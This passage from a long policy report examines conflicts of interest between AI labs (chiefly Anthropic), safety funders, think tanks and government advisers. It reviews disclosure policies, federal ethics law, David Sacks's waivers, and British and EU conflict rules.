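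Amodei's answer is incomplete. Start-ups that build products on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but those that train their own frontier models are its competitors, and a law could burden only the competitors. SB 53 is a better defence for Anthropic because it exempts smaller developers. The federal rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A growing competitor could still exceed those thresholds, but most start-ups are far below them.

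Anthropic's record also doesn't fit Sacks's theory very well. A company that wanted strict rules in order to shut out competitors would probably have welcomed licensing, the original SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Anthropic opposed licensing and tried to soften both bills. Its self-interest seems to have shaped a proposal most in October 2026, and the resulting bill had weak enforcement. This looks more like the danger that worried most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study, which is that companies will use their influence to get rules that are too lax.

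The accusers had money at stake too. Sacks is a venture capitalist and needed ethics waivers for some of his government work. A month after his post, a draft executive order repeated the charge, blaming "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for state AI laws. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* noted that the order's main legal argument closely resembled one published that September by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders, whose AI investments could suffer under strict state laws, help fund Leading the Future, a super PAC network that campaigns for lighter regulation. Meta put $65 million into its own election campaign on AI, then withdrew $25 million. Sacks could still be right about Anthropic, but judging the two sides only by who stood to gain would discredit his side too.

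### Who broke with whom

The table sets out the public positions in each dispute.

| Dispute | The labs | Safety-aligned actors | Break with Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2023 | Altman for, Clark against | Alstott, Matheny and Scharre for | Yes |
| Chip export controls, from 2020 | Anthropic for; OpenAI has stopped supporting them | CSET researchers and Buchanan for | No |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic wanted it weakened; OpenAI against | Hendrycks's group for stronger powers | Yes |
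| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic for | Safety advocates for | No |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic objected, then welcomed a narrower version | Many safety advocates for the original | Yes |
| Massachusetts bill, 2026 | Anthropic for, OpenAI against its wording | Encode and the Secure AI Project for | No |
| Anthropic's federal draft, October 2026 | Anthropic proposed it | Calvin, Soares and Hashim against; Bullock preferred the FRONTIER Act | Yes |

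Safety advocates disagreed with Anthropic in four of the seven disputes, and people with documented links to its investors or their foundations did so in three (licensing, SB 1047 and the federal draft). In the three disputes where advocates didn't disagree with Anthropic, they had little reason to, because it supported roughly what they already wanted. This record contradicts the claim that the network simply repeats Anthropic's requests.

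Ties might still make people slower to criticise Anthropic, or gentler when they do, which a list of public positions would not show. The seven disputes are a very small sample, and they overlap because the same organisations and some of the same people appear in several of them. The ties also differ in strength. Karnofsky's marriage gives him a direct interest worth billions of dollars, whereas Soares's institute has only taken donations from an Anthropic investor. Most of the people who broke with Anthropic had the weaker kind of tie. Some organisations never take a position that could be tested. CNAS, for example, takes no institutional positions on policy.

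Much of the relevant advice is private. Alstott asked recipients of his licensing proposal to keep it and his name off the public internet, and it became known only because Politico obtained his email. Anthropic's draft bill also became public through a leak. In the same month, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* (2026) relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that a bipartisan Senate bill on AI risks was on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic may have been resisting a weak bill or a strong one, depending on what it objected to. Safety advocates who helped draft such a bill, or who advised Anthropic on how to respond, would not appear in the table.

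The main difficulty in answering this question is that shared beliefs can explain both the ties and the positions, and no published study has separated the two effects. The cases in which advisers broke with Anthropic show that beliefs can outweigh ties when the two openly conflict, but they don't show how often a tie swayed an adviser who was undecided.

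## How have funders, think tanks and companies disclosed and managed the ties?

Outsiders cannot tell how often a tie has swayed an undecided adviser, so they have to rely on safeguards. An organisation can disclose a tie, keep the person out of certain decisions (recusal), give up the conflicting interest (divestiture), or raise money from someone with no stake in a lab. Safety funders have relied heavily on disclosure, and much of it is now private.

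### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships

Open Philanthropy disclosed its ties to OpenAI staff in the last two sentences of its March 2017 explanation of the OpenAI grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela.

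The disclosure also casts doubt on the reasoning that comes before it. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable organisations "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and had discussed the grant with those advisers. It did not say which advisers it meant, whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the discussions, or who had approved the grant, and it named no independent reviewer. Readers therefore had no way to find out whether OpenAI's own researchers had helped to win the grant for their employer. Open Philanthropy also counted the informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage, because they would help communication.

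Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. It kept a few where people had already discussed the relationship in public, or where readers needed to know about it to understand the basic case for a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that its thinking about what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators, the staff who assess possible grants, still had to tell the people who approved them about any relevant relationship. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out grants to people its staff knew, because it expected to miss some of its best opportunities if it did.

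The privacy argument is reasonable, especially for a junior researcher who never chose to be a public figure. But Open Philanthropy could have protected privacy and still disclosed the ties. A sentence such as "the investigator has a close friend at this organisation, so a colleague reviewed the grant" identifies nobody. Removing the old disclosures is harder to defend, because the information was already public. Researchers could have used them to check, for instance, whether applicants with friends at Open Philanthropy received larger grants than similar applicants without them.

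### Coefficient Giving's present policy

Under the current policy, each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with her grants. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports her financially. She must update it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the list, consults the leadership and recommends what to do. In a mild case, she only has to tell the people who approve the grant. In a more serious case, an independent reviewer also assesses the grant, or she takes no part in the decision. Staff who hide a conflict may face consequences in their performance reviews.

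Suppose an investigator whose partner works at Anthropic is considering a $2 million grant to a group that criticises the labs' safety plans. The conflict is easy to miss because Anthropic is not the applicant. The policy asks her to disclose any interest that might cause a conflict, which would include this one, but she would have to realise that the grant could hurt Anthropic. If she reports it, the legal team can pass the grant to a colleague. But in a field this small, the colleague may have friends at Anthropic too. The team also considers whether suitable reviewers are available, so a shortage could lead it to choose a weaker remedy.

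Coefficient Giving's staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or trade on confidential information. A trading ban does not require anyone to sell, so someone who joined with shares in a lab might be able to keep them, and might not be allowed to sell them if the lab were on the list. The policy exempts index funds. These will probably buy Anthropic shares now that the company is publicly traded, but the exemption is sensible because one company makes up only a small part of a broad fund.

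The public summary of the policy changed between August 2025 and June 2026. The older version, from Open Philanthropy, had no section on board seats. The newer one generally advises staff to observe nonprofit boards or send them detailed feedback instead of joining them. Because the section is about nonprofits, a literal reading would exclude seats on company boards, such as Luke Muehlhauser's at Anthropic. The newer summary also omits some of the older one's contents, including the example of a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee and a rule against giving government officials anything of value without legal clearance. Coefficient Giving's internal policy may still contain both.

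The summary leaves two larger gaps. It does not explain who decides when the conflict involves the leadership, as it did in 2017, although the legal team consults the leadership about remedies. It also applies to staff, so an investigator has to report her own shares in a lab, but it does not mention donors' investments. Most of the money she recommends in grants comes from a couple who put an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit.

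Outsiders can read the summary, look up grants and compare them with marriages or board seats reported in the press, but they cannot see the investigators' lists, the companies on the restricted list or the legal team's recommendations. With little effort, and without naming anyone, Coefficient Giving could disclose more by publishing how many AI grants involved a declared conflict each year and how many of those led to an outside review or a recusal.

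### Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Matheny

Karnofsky has publicly said that his marriage gives him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, where his wife used to work. The statement disclosed the interest but not its size, which matters a great deal. A disclosure attached to one article also does not reach people who encounter the author's ideas in a Senate briefing or another writer's summary.

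Even if Daniela Amodei keeps her non-binding pledge to give away 80% of her shares, each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price will add about $48 million to her household's wealth. Keeping the pledge also need not weaken her control over Anthropic. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing before losing their vote in the company that holds the founders' special share.

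As a grantmaker, Karnofsky could recuse himself from decisions about Anthropic. Recusal would not have solved the problem once he moved into policy work and wrote about safety standards for frontier labs, because almost any standard would affect the company. Critics can fairly object that disclosing his marriage left readers to guess how much it had affected his advice.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy stated that Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board involved no money. Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic was a private company and did not have to publish its directors' shareholdings. The statement also did not mention the duty of loyalty he owed the company as a director.

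RAND's defence of Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee" also failed to address non-financial conflicts. He left Anthropic's trust in December 2023, and Anthropic later explained on its web page about the trust that he had wanted to pre-empt any conflict with RAND's policy work. This implies that a trustee without a financial stake can still have a conflict. RAND reviewed his seat but did not publish the review. Leaving was a much stronger remedy because it ended his duties to the trust, but it could not undo any advice he had given while he held both posts.

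Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), still describes the trustees in the same words, which do not cover friendships, former employers or hopes of a job at Anthropic.

### Moskovitz's transfer as a remedy

Moskovitz and Tuna went beyond disclosure and moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. If Moskovitz's account is right, this dealt with their personal conflict of interest about as well as selling the shares would have.

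To end their grantees' dependence on the share price as well, the nonprofit would have to sell the shares and invest in something unrelated to AI. Even at Forbes's lower estimate of the stake, a nonprofit that had sold it a year before the listing to avoid a conflict of interest would have had over $3 billion less to give to charity. Understandably, the couple did not ask for that, especially since private shares are also difficult to sell. Now that Anthropic is listed, the choice will be much easier once early shareholders are free to sell.

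The couple have not named the nonprofit, so a think tank that receives one of its grants might not know that the money depends on Anthropic, and in that case could not disclose this to the officials it advises.

Giving shares to a charity does not necessarily make their votes independent of the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two irrevocable agreements let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote the shares of charitable shareholders. These charities still gain or lose with the share price, but they have given him the votes they could have used to press for safer conduct.

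### What a stock market listing reveals

Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 but did not announce it. As a private company, it had more freedom than a listed one to keep such a hire quiet. Fortune reported the hire in February, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed it.

Securities and Exchange Commission rules require a listed company to report any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a material interest. A salary counts as a transaction, and close relatives include spouses, siblings and in-laws. The rules apply to Karnofsky as both the president's husband and the chief executive's brother-in-law. If he earns more than the threshold, the company must report his pay in its prospectus, which covers the previous three years, and then in its yearly disclosures.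 Nasdaq also requires the audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review such transactions for conflicts of interest.

Unpaid roles can fall outside these rules. Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* mentions that Daniela Amodei's husband works for Anthropic and that Dario Amodei's wife, Cami Clark, advises it informally. Clark may have more influence than many employees, but there is no transaction to report unless she is paid or has other material dealings with the company.

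The prospectus gives the most detail about the household's income. Daniela Amodei received $16.41 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the end of the year, she also held 1.7 million shares that she had not yet fully earned, which would be worth about $143 million at the offer price. Before the filing, readers of Karnofsky's work could learn that he had an interest in Anthropic but could only guess at these amounts.

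The rules reveal much less about safety donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose reported stakes are far below the 5% at which outside investors must be named. The SEC's rule exists to inform investors about who might control the company, so a 1% stake in Anthropic is too small to trigger it, even though a donor with that stake may matter enormously to a small field of nonprofits.

Two other SEC requirements may help. Directors and top executives must report most trades in their company's shares within two business days, so the public will quickly learn if Daniela Amodei sells. Institutions that manage at least $100 million of listed American shares must publish those holdings every quarter. This can include a nonprofit that manages its own investments, so the unnamed nonprofit could have to disclose an Anthropic stake in early 2027, although an outside fund manager might file instead,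 without naming it.

A listing also makes a company disclose arrangements that it has no duty to change. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose candidates for the board, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating committee. The prospectus discloses her role to investors but gives them no power to prevent it. Financial Express reports that the audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors.

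### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure relies on people discounting advice by roughly the right amount when they learn of a conflict. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars, which the students saw briefly and from a distance, and paid them more for accurate guesses. Other students, who had a better look, advised them.

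Advisers in one group earned more when the guess was accurate, while those in the other two groups earned more when it was high. Only one of those two groups told the guessers that advisers earned more for high guesses. The table gives rounded averages.

| What advisers were paid for | Advice | Guess | How far the guess fell below the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 | $2 |
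| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict took about $3 more off the advice, but their advisers had raised it by $4. These guessers earned the least money.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Some may have felt entitled to exaggerate because the guessers had received fair warning. Others may have expected the guessers to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. The guessers had no good way to work out how much to discount the advice.

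A congressional aide would have the same difficulty if an analyst recommended yearly audits of frontier labs and mentioned that her think tank's main donor had put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. The aide could not discount a recommendation for audits by 20%, and he would not know whether the shares made her too friendly to Anthropic or too anxious to look independent. He might ignore good advice, or trust her more because she was honest about the tie.

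The experiment's conditions were harsher than those of most real cases, however. Its advisers gained directly from misleading people they would never face again. A think tank analyst usually has a much weaker incentive to mislead officials, and she will lose influence if they find her unreliable. The aide can also ask someone else, which the guessers could not do.

Disclosure may work better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, so that they could say they had none. This suggests a further drawback to Open Philanthropy's decision to stop publishing relationships. A grantmaker might decline a board seat if the public will read about it, but accept if only her colleagues will know. Disclosure would not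 have the same effect on existing personal ties, such as a marriage or an old friendship, because people would not end them to avoid reporting them.

### Which remedy fixes what

For financial ties, the four remedies run from strongest to weakest roughly as follows.

| Remedy | Problem it fixes | Problems it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Divestiture | A household's gain from a lab's success | Friendships, hopes of a job, and grantees' dependence if a charity keeps the shares |
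| Separate funding | An organisation's dependence on a donor with lab shares | Staff members' own shares and friendships, and the new donor's interests |
| Recusal | The person's part in a particular decision | The tie itself, and informal influence on colleagues |
| Disclosure | Other people's ignorance of the tie | The tie, and the person's part in the decision |

Divestiture ranks first among ways to manage a tie because it removes the financial interest and outsiders can sometimes verify it. The clearest example in this field is Dan Hendrycks giving up his stake in Gray Swan, because nobody had to judge his motives.

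Recusal becomes the best remedy when the tie is personal, because selling shares or finding a new donor doesn't remove the conflict created by, for example, a marriage to a lab's president. But recusal works only when the conflict affects a limited set of decisions. A grantmaker married to someone at Anthropic can leave one grant to a colleague, but an official with a similar tie whose whole job is to regulate frontier labs would have to stay out of most of their work, and should probably do a different job.

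Disclosure is the weakest remedy, but the others often depend on it, since nobody can demand a recusal over a relationship they don't know about. It works best when it is specific and appears where people need it. Transformer, for instance, disclosed in an article about Anthropic employees' donations that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. A policy paper sent to an official should likewise list the author's shares, relevant family ties and largest funders, and say what the organisation did about any conflict.

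Separate funding would help think tanks most, since their ties are mostly indirect. A think tank that gets $8 million of its $10 million budget from one donor can hardly risk offending that donor, whereas one that gets $2 million from each of five unrelated donors can lose one and keep four-fifths of its staff. METR has partly separated its funding by refusing money from the labs and their employees, though it accepts money from an Anthropic investor. Donors who care about catastrophic AI risk and have no connection to a lab are scarce, and their share of the money will shrink if Anthropic's founders keep their pledges. Governments could pay instead, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done for METR, but a group that depends on public grants may hesitate to criticise the officials it advises.

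## What do government ethics rules require, and how were they applied?

Foundations and think tanks write their own conflict-of-interest rules, but American officials are also subject to criminal law. A federal employee who works on a matter that affects his own finances can go to prison, even if his advice was good. The law covers the interests of only a short list of people and organisations, so it clearly applies to a former lab researcher who still owns shares but hardly applies to an adviser whose think tank depends on a shareholder's grants.

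### Whose money counts under the criminal rule

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. According to the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), taking part includes making recommendations and giving advice, so the ban also covers advisers who make no decisions themselves. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the breach was wilful.

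The law treats the financial interests of these people and organisations as the employee's own:

- a spouse or minor child
- a general partner in a business
- an organisation that the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- anyone with whom the employee is negotiating about a future job, or has already arranged one.

If Holden Karnofsky took a federal AI job today, the federal conflict-of-interest rule would treat all of his wife Daniela Amodei's Anthropic shares as his own. It would not count her brother Dario's shares, because it does not cover siblings or in-laws. It does not cover fiancés either, so it would not have counted Daniela's interests in 2017, when she and Karnofsky were engaged. A regulator who hopes to work for a lab one day can act on matters that affect it until the two start negotiating a job.

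A "particular matter" can be a decision about one company or a rule for a small, identifiable group of companies. A testing standard for frontier models would qualify because only a few companies build them, but a plan to teach AI in schools would not, because it affects too many people in too many ways.

### Former employers, outside pay and later lobbying

A separate regulation deals with loyalty. For a year after leaving an organisation, a federal employee should stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would question his impartiality. The same applies to his spouse's current employer. His agency can let him take part anyway if its need for him is great enough. The regulation covers matters with named parties, such as a contract or a test of one company's model, but not general rules for an industry. It does not list friendships, but an employee worried about one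 can ask the agency to decide whether he should take part.

Regular federal employees may not accept outside pay for their government work, so a lab cannot supplement a former researcher's salary. A university or nonprofit that lends someone to an agency may keep paying them. An employee who receives a special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer because they are joining the government must normally stay out of matters involving that employer for two years.

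The rules for former officials limit lobbying more than employment. A former official may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a testing agreement, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. The rules do not stop an official from joining a lab the day after leaving the agency that tested its models, or from advising the lab behind the scenes on how to deal with that agency.

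Senior officials file public financial reports, which list their households' holdings in broad ranges of value. Less senior staff whose work could create conflicts file confidential reports. Many of the technical experts whom agencies borrow or hire for AI work file confidential reports, so the public cannot find out whether they own shares in AI labs.

### A researcher joins a federal AI office

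A hypothetical researcher leaves Anthropic to test frontier models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. She owns 10,000 vested shares and has unvested options on 5,000 more. Her husband still works at Anthropic, owns 4,000 vested shares, and receives more each year as part of his pay. At the offer price of $83 a share, the couple's vested shares are worth about $1.16 million.

She will normally lose the unvested options when she leaves, in which case they create no conflict. If Anthropic lets her keep them, they count as a financial interest, and the company's decision may also trigger the two-year rule on special payments.

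The simplest solution for her own shares is to sell them. She would receive $830,000 and, if she paid almost nothing for the shares, owe about $166,000 in federal tax at the top rate of 20% on long-term gains. If she obtains a "certificate of divestiture" before she sells, she can put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days and postpone the tax until she sells those investments. This tax relief also covers shares that her husband has to sell. However, he can't sell the shares he has yet to earn, and these also count as her financial interest.

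She would therefore have to recuse herself from tests of Claude and from general standards for frontier models, which would affect the value of her husband's pay. In a small testing office, this work might make up most of her job.

Her remaining option is a waiver. She would have to disclose the interest in full, and the official responsible for her appointment would have to decide in writing, before she acted, that it was "not so substantial" as to affect her work. That decision would be hard to justify for a couple with over a million dollars in one lab. Anyone may request a copy of the waiver, though the agency can withhold parts of it.

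Her position improves somewhat once Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

| | While the lab is private | Once its shares trade |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | Usually needs the lab's consent and a willing buyer | Takes minutes, after any lock-up ends |
| Small holdings | No exemption, however few the shares | Up to $15,000 exempt when the lab is a party, and up to $25,000 for general rules |
| Judging a waiver | The agency must estimate what the shares are worth | The market sets a price |
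| Year-long impartiality rule | Applies | Applies |

The Office of Government Ethics raised the first of these limits from $5,000 to $15,000 in *67 FR 12443* (2002). The limits apply to the whole household. At $83 a share, $15,000 is about 180 shares, so the couple would have to sell almost all their shares to qualify. They would also have to watch the price, because a rise could end the exemption. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, which would have put 180 shares over the limit at almost $17,500.

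Even within the limit, the impartiality rule would bar her from testing Claude while her husband worked at Anthropic, unless the agency gave her permission. If he moved to a company outside AI and they sold all their shares, she could help write testing standards for the whole industry on her first day, but she would have to wait until a year after leaving Anthropic to test Claude without permission. This seems backwards, since an industry standard could be worth far more to Anthropic than one test result.

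### Why donors fall outside the law

Someone on loan to an agency is still an employee of the home institution, so section 208 covers that institution's finances. When Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown University's CSET to the White House, he would have needed an exemption or a waiver to work on a decision about a grant to Georgetown.

An exemption for academics in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets a government employee on leave from a university work on general rules that affect the university only as one of a class. In the regulation's example, a Berkeley professor at the Defense Department may help write standards for monitoring all of the department's grants, although Berkeley receives some. An employee may not help design a research programme if his university is one of only two or three that could realistically win the funding. Buchanan told the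 Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship, so the exemption probably covered him. It would not cover someone on loan from a think tank outside a university.

Donors to the home institution are not on section 208's list. Their interests could matter only if a government decision affected the institution's own finances through its effect on the donor. The Office of Government Ethics explains in its summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, that an interest disqualifies an employee only if there is a "close causal link" between the matter and the effect on that interest. For Buchanan, a White House policy would have had to hurt Anthropic, reduce the value of Moskovitz's shares, leave Open Philanthropy with less to give away, and lead it to cut its grants to CSET. Each step is possible, but the last two depend on choices that nobody could have predicted, so the interest would almost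 certainly not have disqualified him.

Most of the indirect ties in this field also fail that test. The impartiality rule doesn't cover them either, because it applies to an employee's recent employers and not to the people who financed those employers. The limit has a practical reason, which is that staff at a large university could not know what all of its thousands of donors own, and it would be unfair to make that ignorance a crime. This argument is much weaker for a centre that gets nearly all its money from one foundation, and an agency could ask such a centre to name its main donor without imposing criminal penalties.

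Another exemption lets outside experts on federal advisory committees help with general recommendations that affect their employer along with the rest of its industry. A drug company employee, for instance, may advise on standards for vaccine trials while the company is developing a vaccine. But the exemption doesn't cover stock in the employer. In one of the regulation's examples, an engineer with $20,000 of the employer's stock needs a waiver or the small-holding exemption. Frontier labs pay much of their staff's compensation in stock, so few lab employees could rely on the advisory-committee exemption alone.

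### Congressional fellows

Section 208 does not apply to Congress, so it does not stop a Senate aide with a million dollars of shares in an AI lab from helping to write a licensing bill. An executive branch employee with the same shares would risk prosecution for working on that bill.

Congressional fellows are instead subject to the House's limits on their duties or to the Senate's reporting rules and code of conduct. The Senate code forbids staff to promote legislation if a principal purpose is to further "only" the financial interests of themselves, their immediate family, or a limited class to which they belong. An AI safety bill would almost never fit that description, because its sponsors can always point to a public benefit.

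The Senate is stricter with committee staff. Those paid above a low threshold must sell substantial holdings that the committee's actions may directly affect, unless they get written permission to keep them or make other arrangements, such as recusal. A fellow on the Commerce Committee who still owned shares in a lab would probably have to comply. The fellow from OpenAI whom Politico found in Senator Blumenthal's office worked for a senator, not a committee, so this requirement would not have applied.

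### Paul Christiano

Being a trustee gave Paul Christiano no stake in Anthropic, so when he moved to the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, section 208 would have been a problem only if he or his wife had other relevant holdings. The impartiality rule mattered more. It clearly covered the Alignment Research Center, which he had run until then. Whether it covered Anthropic is less clear, because he had been a trustee of a legally separate body that elected some of Anthropic's directors.

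That August, four months after Christiano left the trust, his institute signed its testing agreement with Anthropic. If the government treated Anthropic as his former employer, he needed permission to work on that agreement or on any test of Claude before April 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a recusal or an authorisation for him, which is normal because the government routinely publishes ethics agreements only for officials who need Senate confirmation. He may have followed every rule, but outsiders cannot easily check.

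His wife, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, so the impartiality rule would have applied if Open Philanthropy had been a party to something he was working on, such as a contract. It would not have applied to Anthropic merely because her employer's main donor owned Anthropic shares, although that is the tie critics of the network care most about.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, one of the safety network's main opponents, received the best-documented waivers in AI policy. He became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in early 2025 as a "special government employee", a part-time status limited to 130 days a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) notes that such employees, unlike regular ones, may take private pay for time they spend working for the government. Sacks remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

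He and the firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related assets, including at least $85 million of his own. A White House waiver of 5 March 2025 let him work on cryptocurrency policy while keeping stakes in private companies that were hard to sell. According to the waiver, as quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), these stakes made up less than 3.8% of his investments and were therefore not substantial enough to affect his work.

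A percentage is a poor test of a very rich official's financial interest. If Sacks's investments came to $500 million, 3.8% would be $19 million, more than a thousand times the $15,000 that a regular employee may hold in a public company. The size of the whole portfolio therefore matters, but Sacks's disclosure form was not public, so Warren had to ask for the figure. She also asked whether the Office of Government Ethics had supported the waiver. The White House had to consult that office but could overrule it, and President Trump had recently dismissed its director.

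Axios (2025) reported in June 2025 that Sacks was selling his holdings in AI companies such as xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo. He and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). He kept these investments while helping to shape the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

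Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers a "sham" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Those last two claims are in tension, because an official needs a waiver only for an interest that would otherwise disqualify him. But he did sell his stakes in the AI companies most obviously affected by federal policy, and the White House posted its memos, so critics could dispute its reasoning. By July 2026 he had given up the adviser's post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI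 Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

### Hogarth, Sunak and Clifford in Britain

British conflict rules rely more on negotiation than on criminal law. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the government's AI taskforce in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies, including Anthropic, that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude) or safety tools for them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told a parliamentary committee by letter that its most senior civil servant had reviewed Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings with him in detail and was arranging safeguards for each one.

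Hogarth's sale removed his clearest financial tie to a frontier lab. The review also covered more than lab shares, since an investor can gain from AI policy through funds and suppliers. He remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural and a director of several technology companies. His post later took up only ten days a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, so the government could hardly have asked him to give up his career as an investor. But outsiders had to trust that the department had chosen the right safeguards for the interests he kept.

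The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) covers Rishi Sunak's job with Anthropic after he left office. The committee found that Sunak had met Dario Amodei at a roundtable in May 2023 but had held no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic and made no decisions specific to it. It therefore did not think people could reasonably see the job as a reward. It was more worried about his inside knowledge and contacts, especially while governments were arguing over how to regulate AI.

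The committee's conditions barred Sunak from using privileged information, lobbying the British government for Anthropic, initiating any contact with it on the company's behalf, or advising on bids or contracts with it. They also limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister. Anthropic agreed in writing and promised that other senior staff would deal with the government.

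All the conditions except the one on privileged information ran for two years from the day Sunak left office, so they expired in July 2026, about nine months after he took the job. As an MP he is still subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying. The committee closed on 12 October 2025, days after publishing the letter, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*. Earlier that year it had also considered an application from Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, to take an external affairs post at Anthropic (Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application*, 2025).

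Matt Clifford helped set up the AI taskforce and the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and he chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. In 2026, after Anthropic hired him to run its international affairs, the government at first let him keep the ARIA post. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to ministers.

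Clifford resigned about a week later, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, ministers asked him to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while they looked for a successor. ARIA and Anthropic both said the barrier between his two roles had held, and nobody alleged that he had done anything improper, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported.

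The Commons committee then asked whether the government's checks were rigorous enough to catch such conflicts before approving an appointment (UK Parliament's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*). It had good reason to ask, because Hogarth's department dealt with his Anthropic shares when it appointed him but let Clifford keep both roles until the committee objected. A salary from Anthropic is also a stronger current tie than a small early investment, and Clifford's new job was to represent the company to governments.

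### Public declarations in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts to advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The panel can formally warn the office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. Its members must be independent of any AI provider and may not take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. Each must also publicly declare their interests.

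In the United States, an expert with similar influence might file only a confidential form. A public declaration lets a journalist or a rival company spot a conflict officials have missed, or object to one they have accepted. Disclosure does not stop a conflicted expert from taking part, so the Act also requires the AI Office to have procedures for managing and preventing conflicts.

Declarations can also cover ties that section 208 leaves out, because a form can include any question. If experts had to declare who funds their research, a scientist at a centre like CSET would have to name Coefficient Giving. Her declaration would not show Moskovitz's Anthropic stake unless she also had to declare what her funders own, which many scientists would not know.
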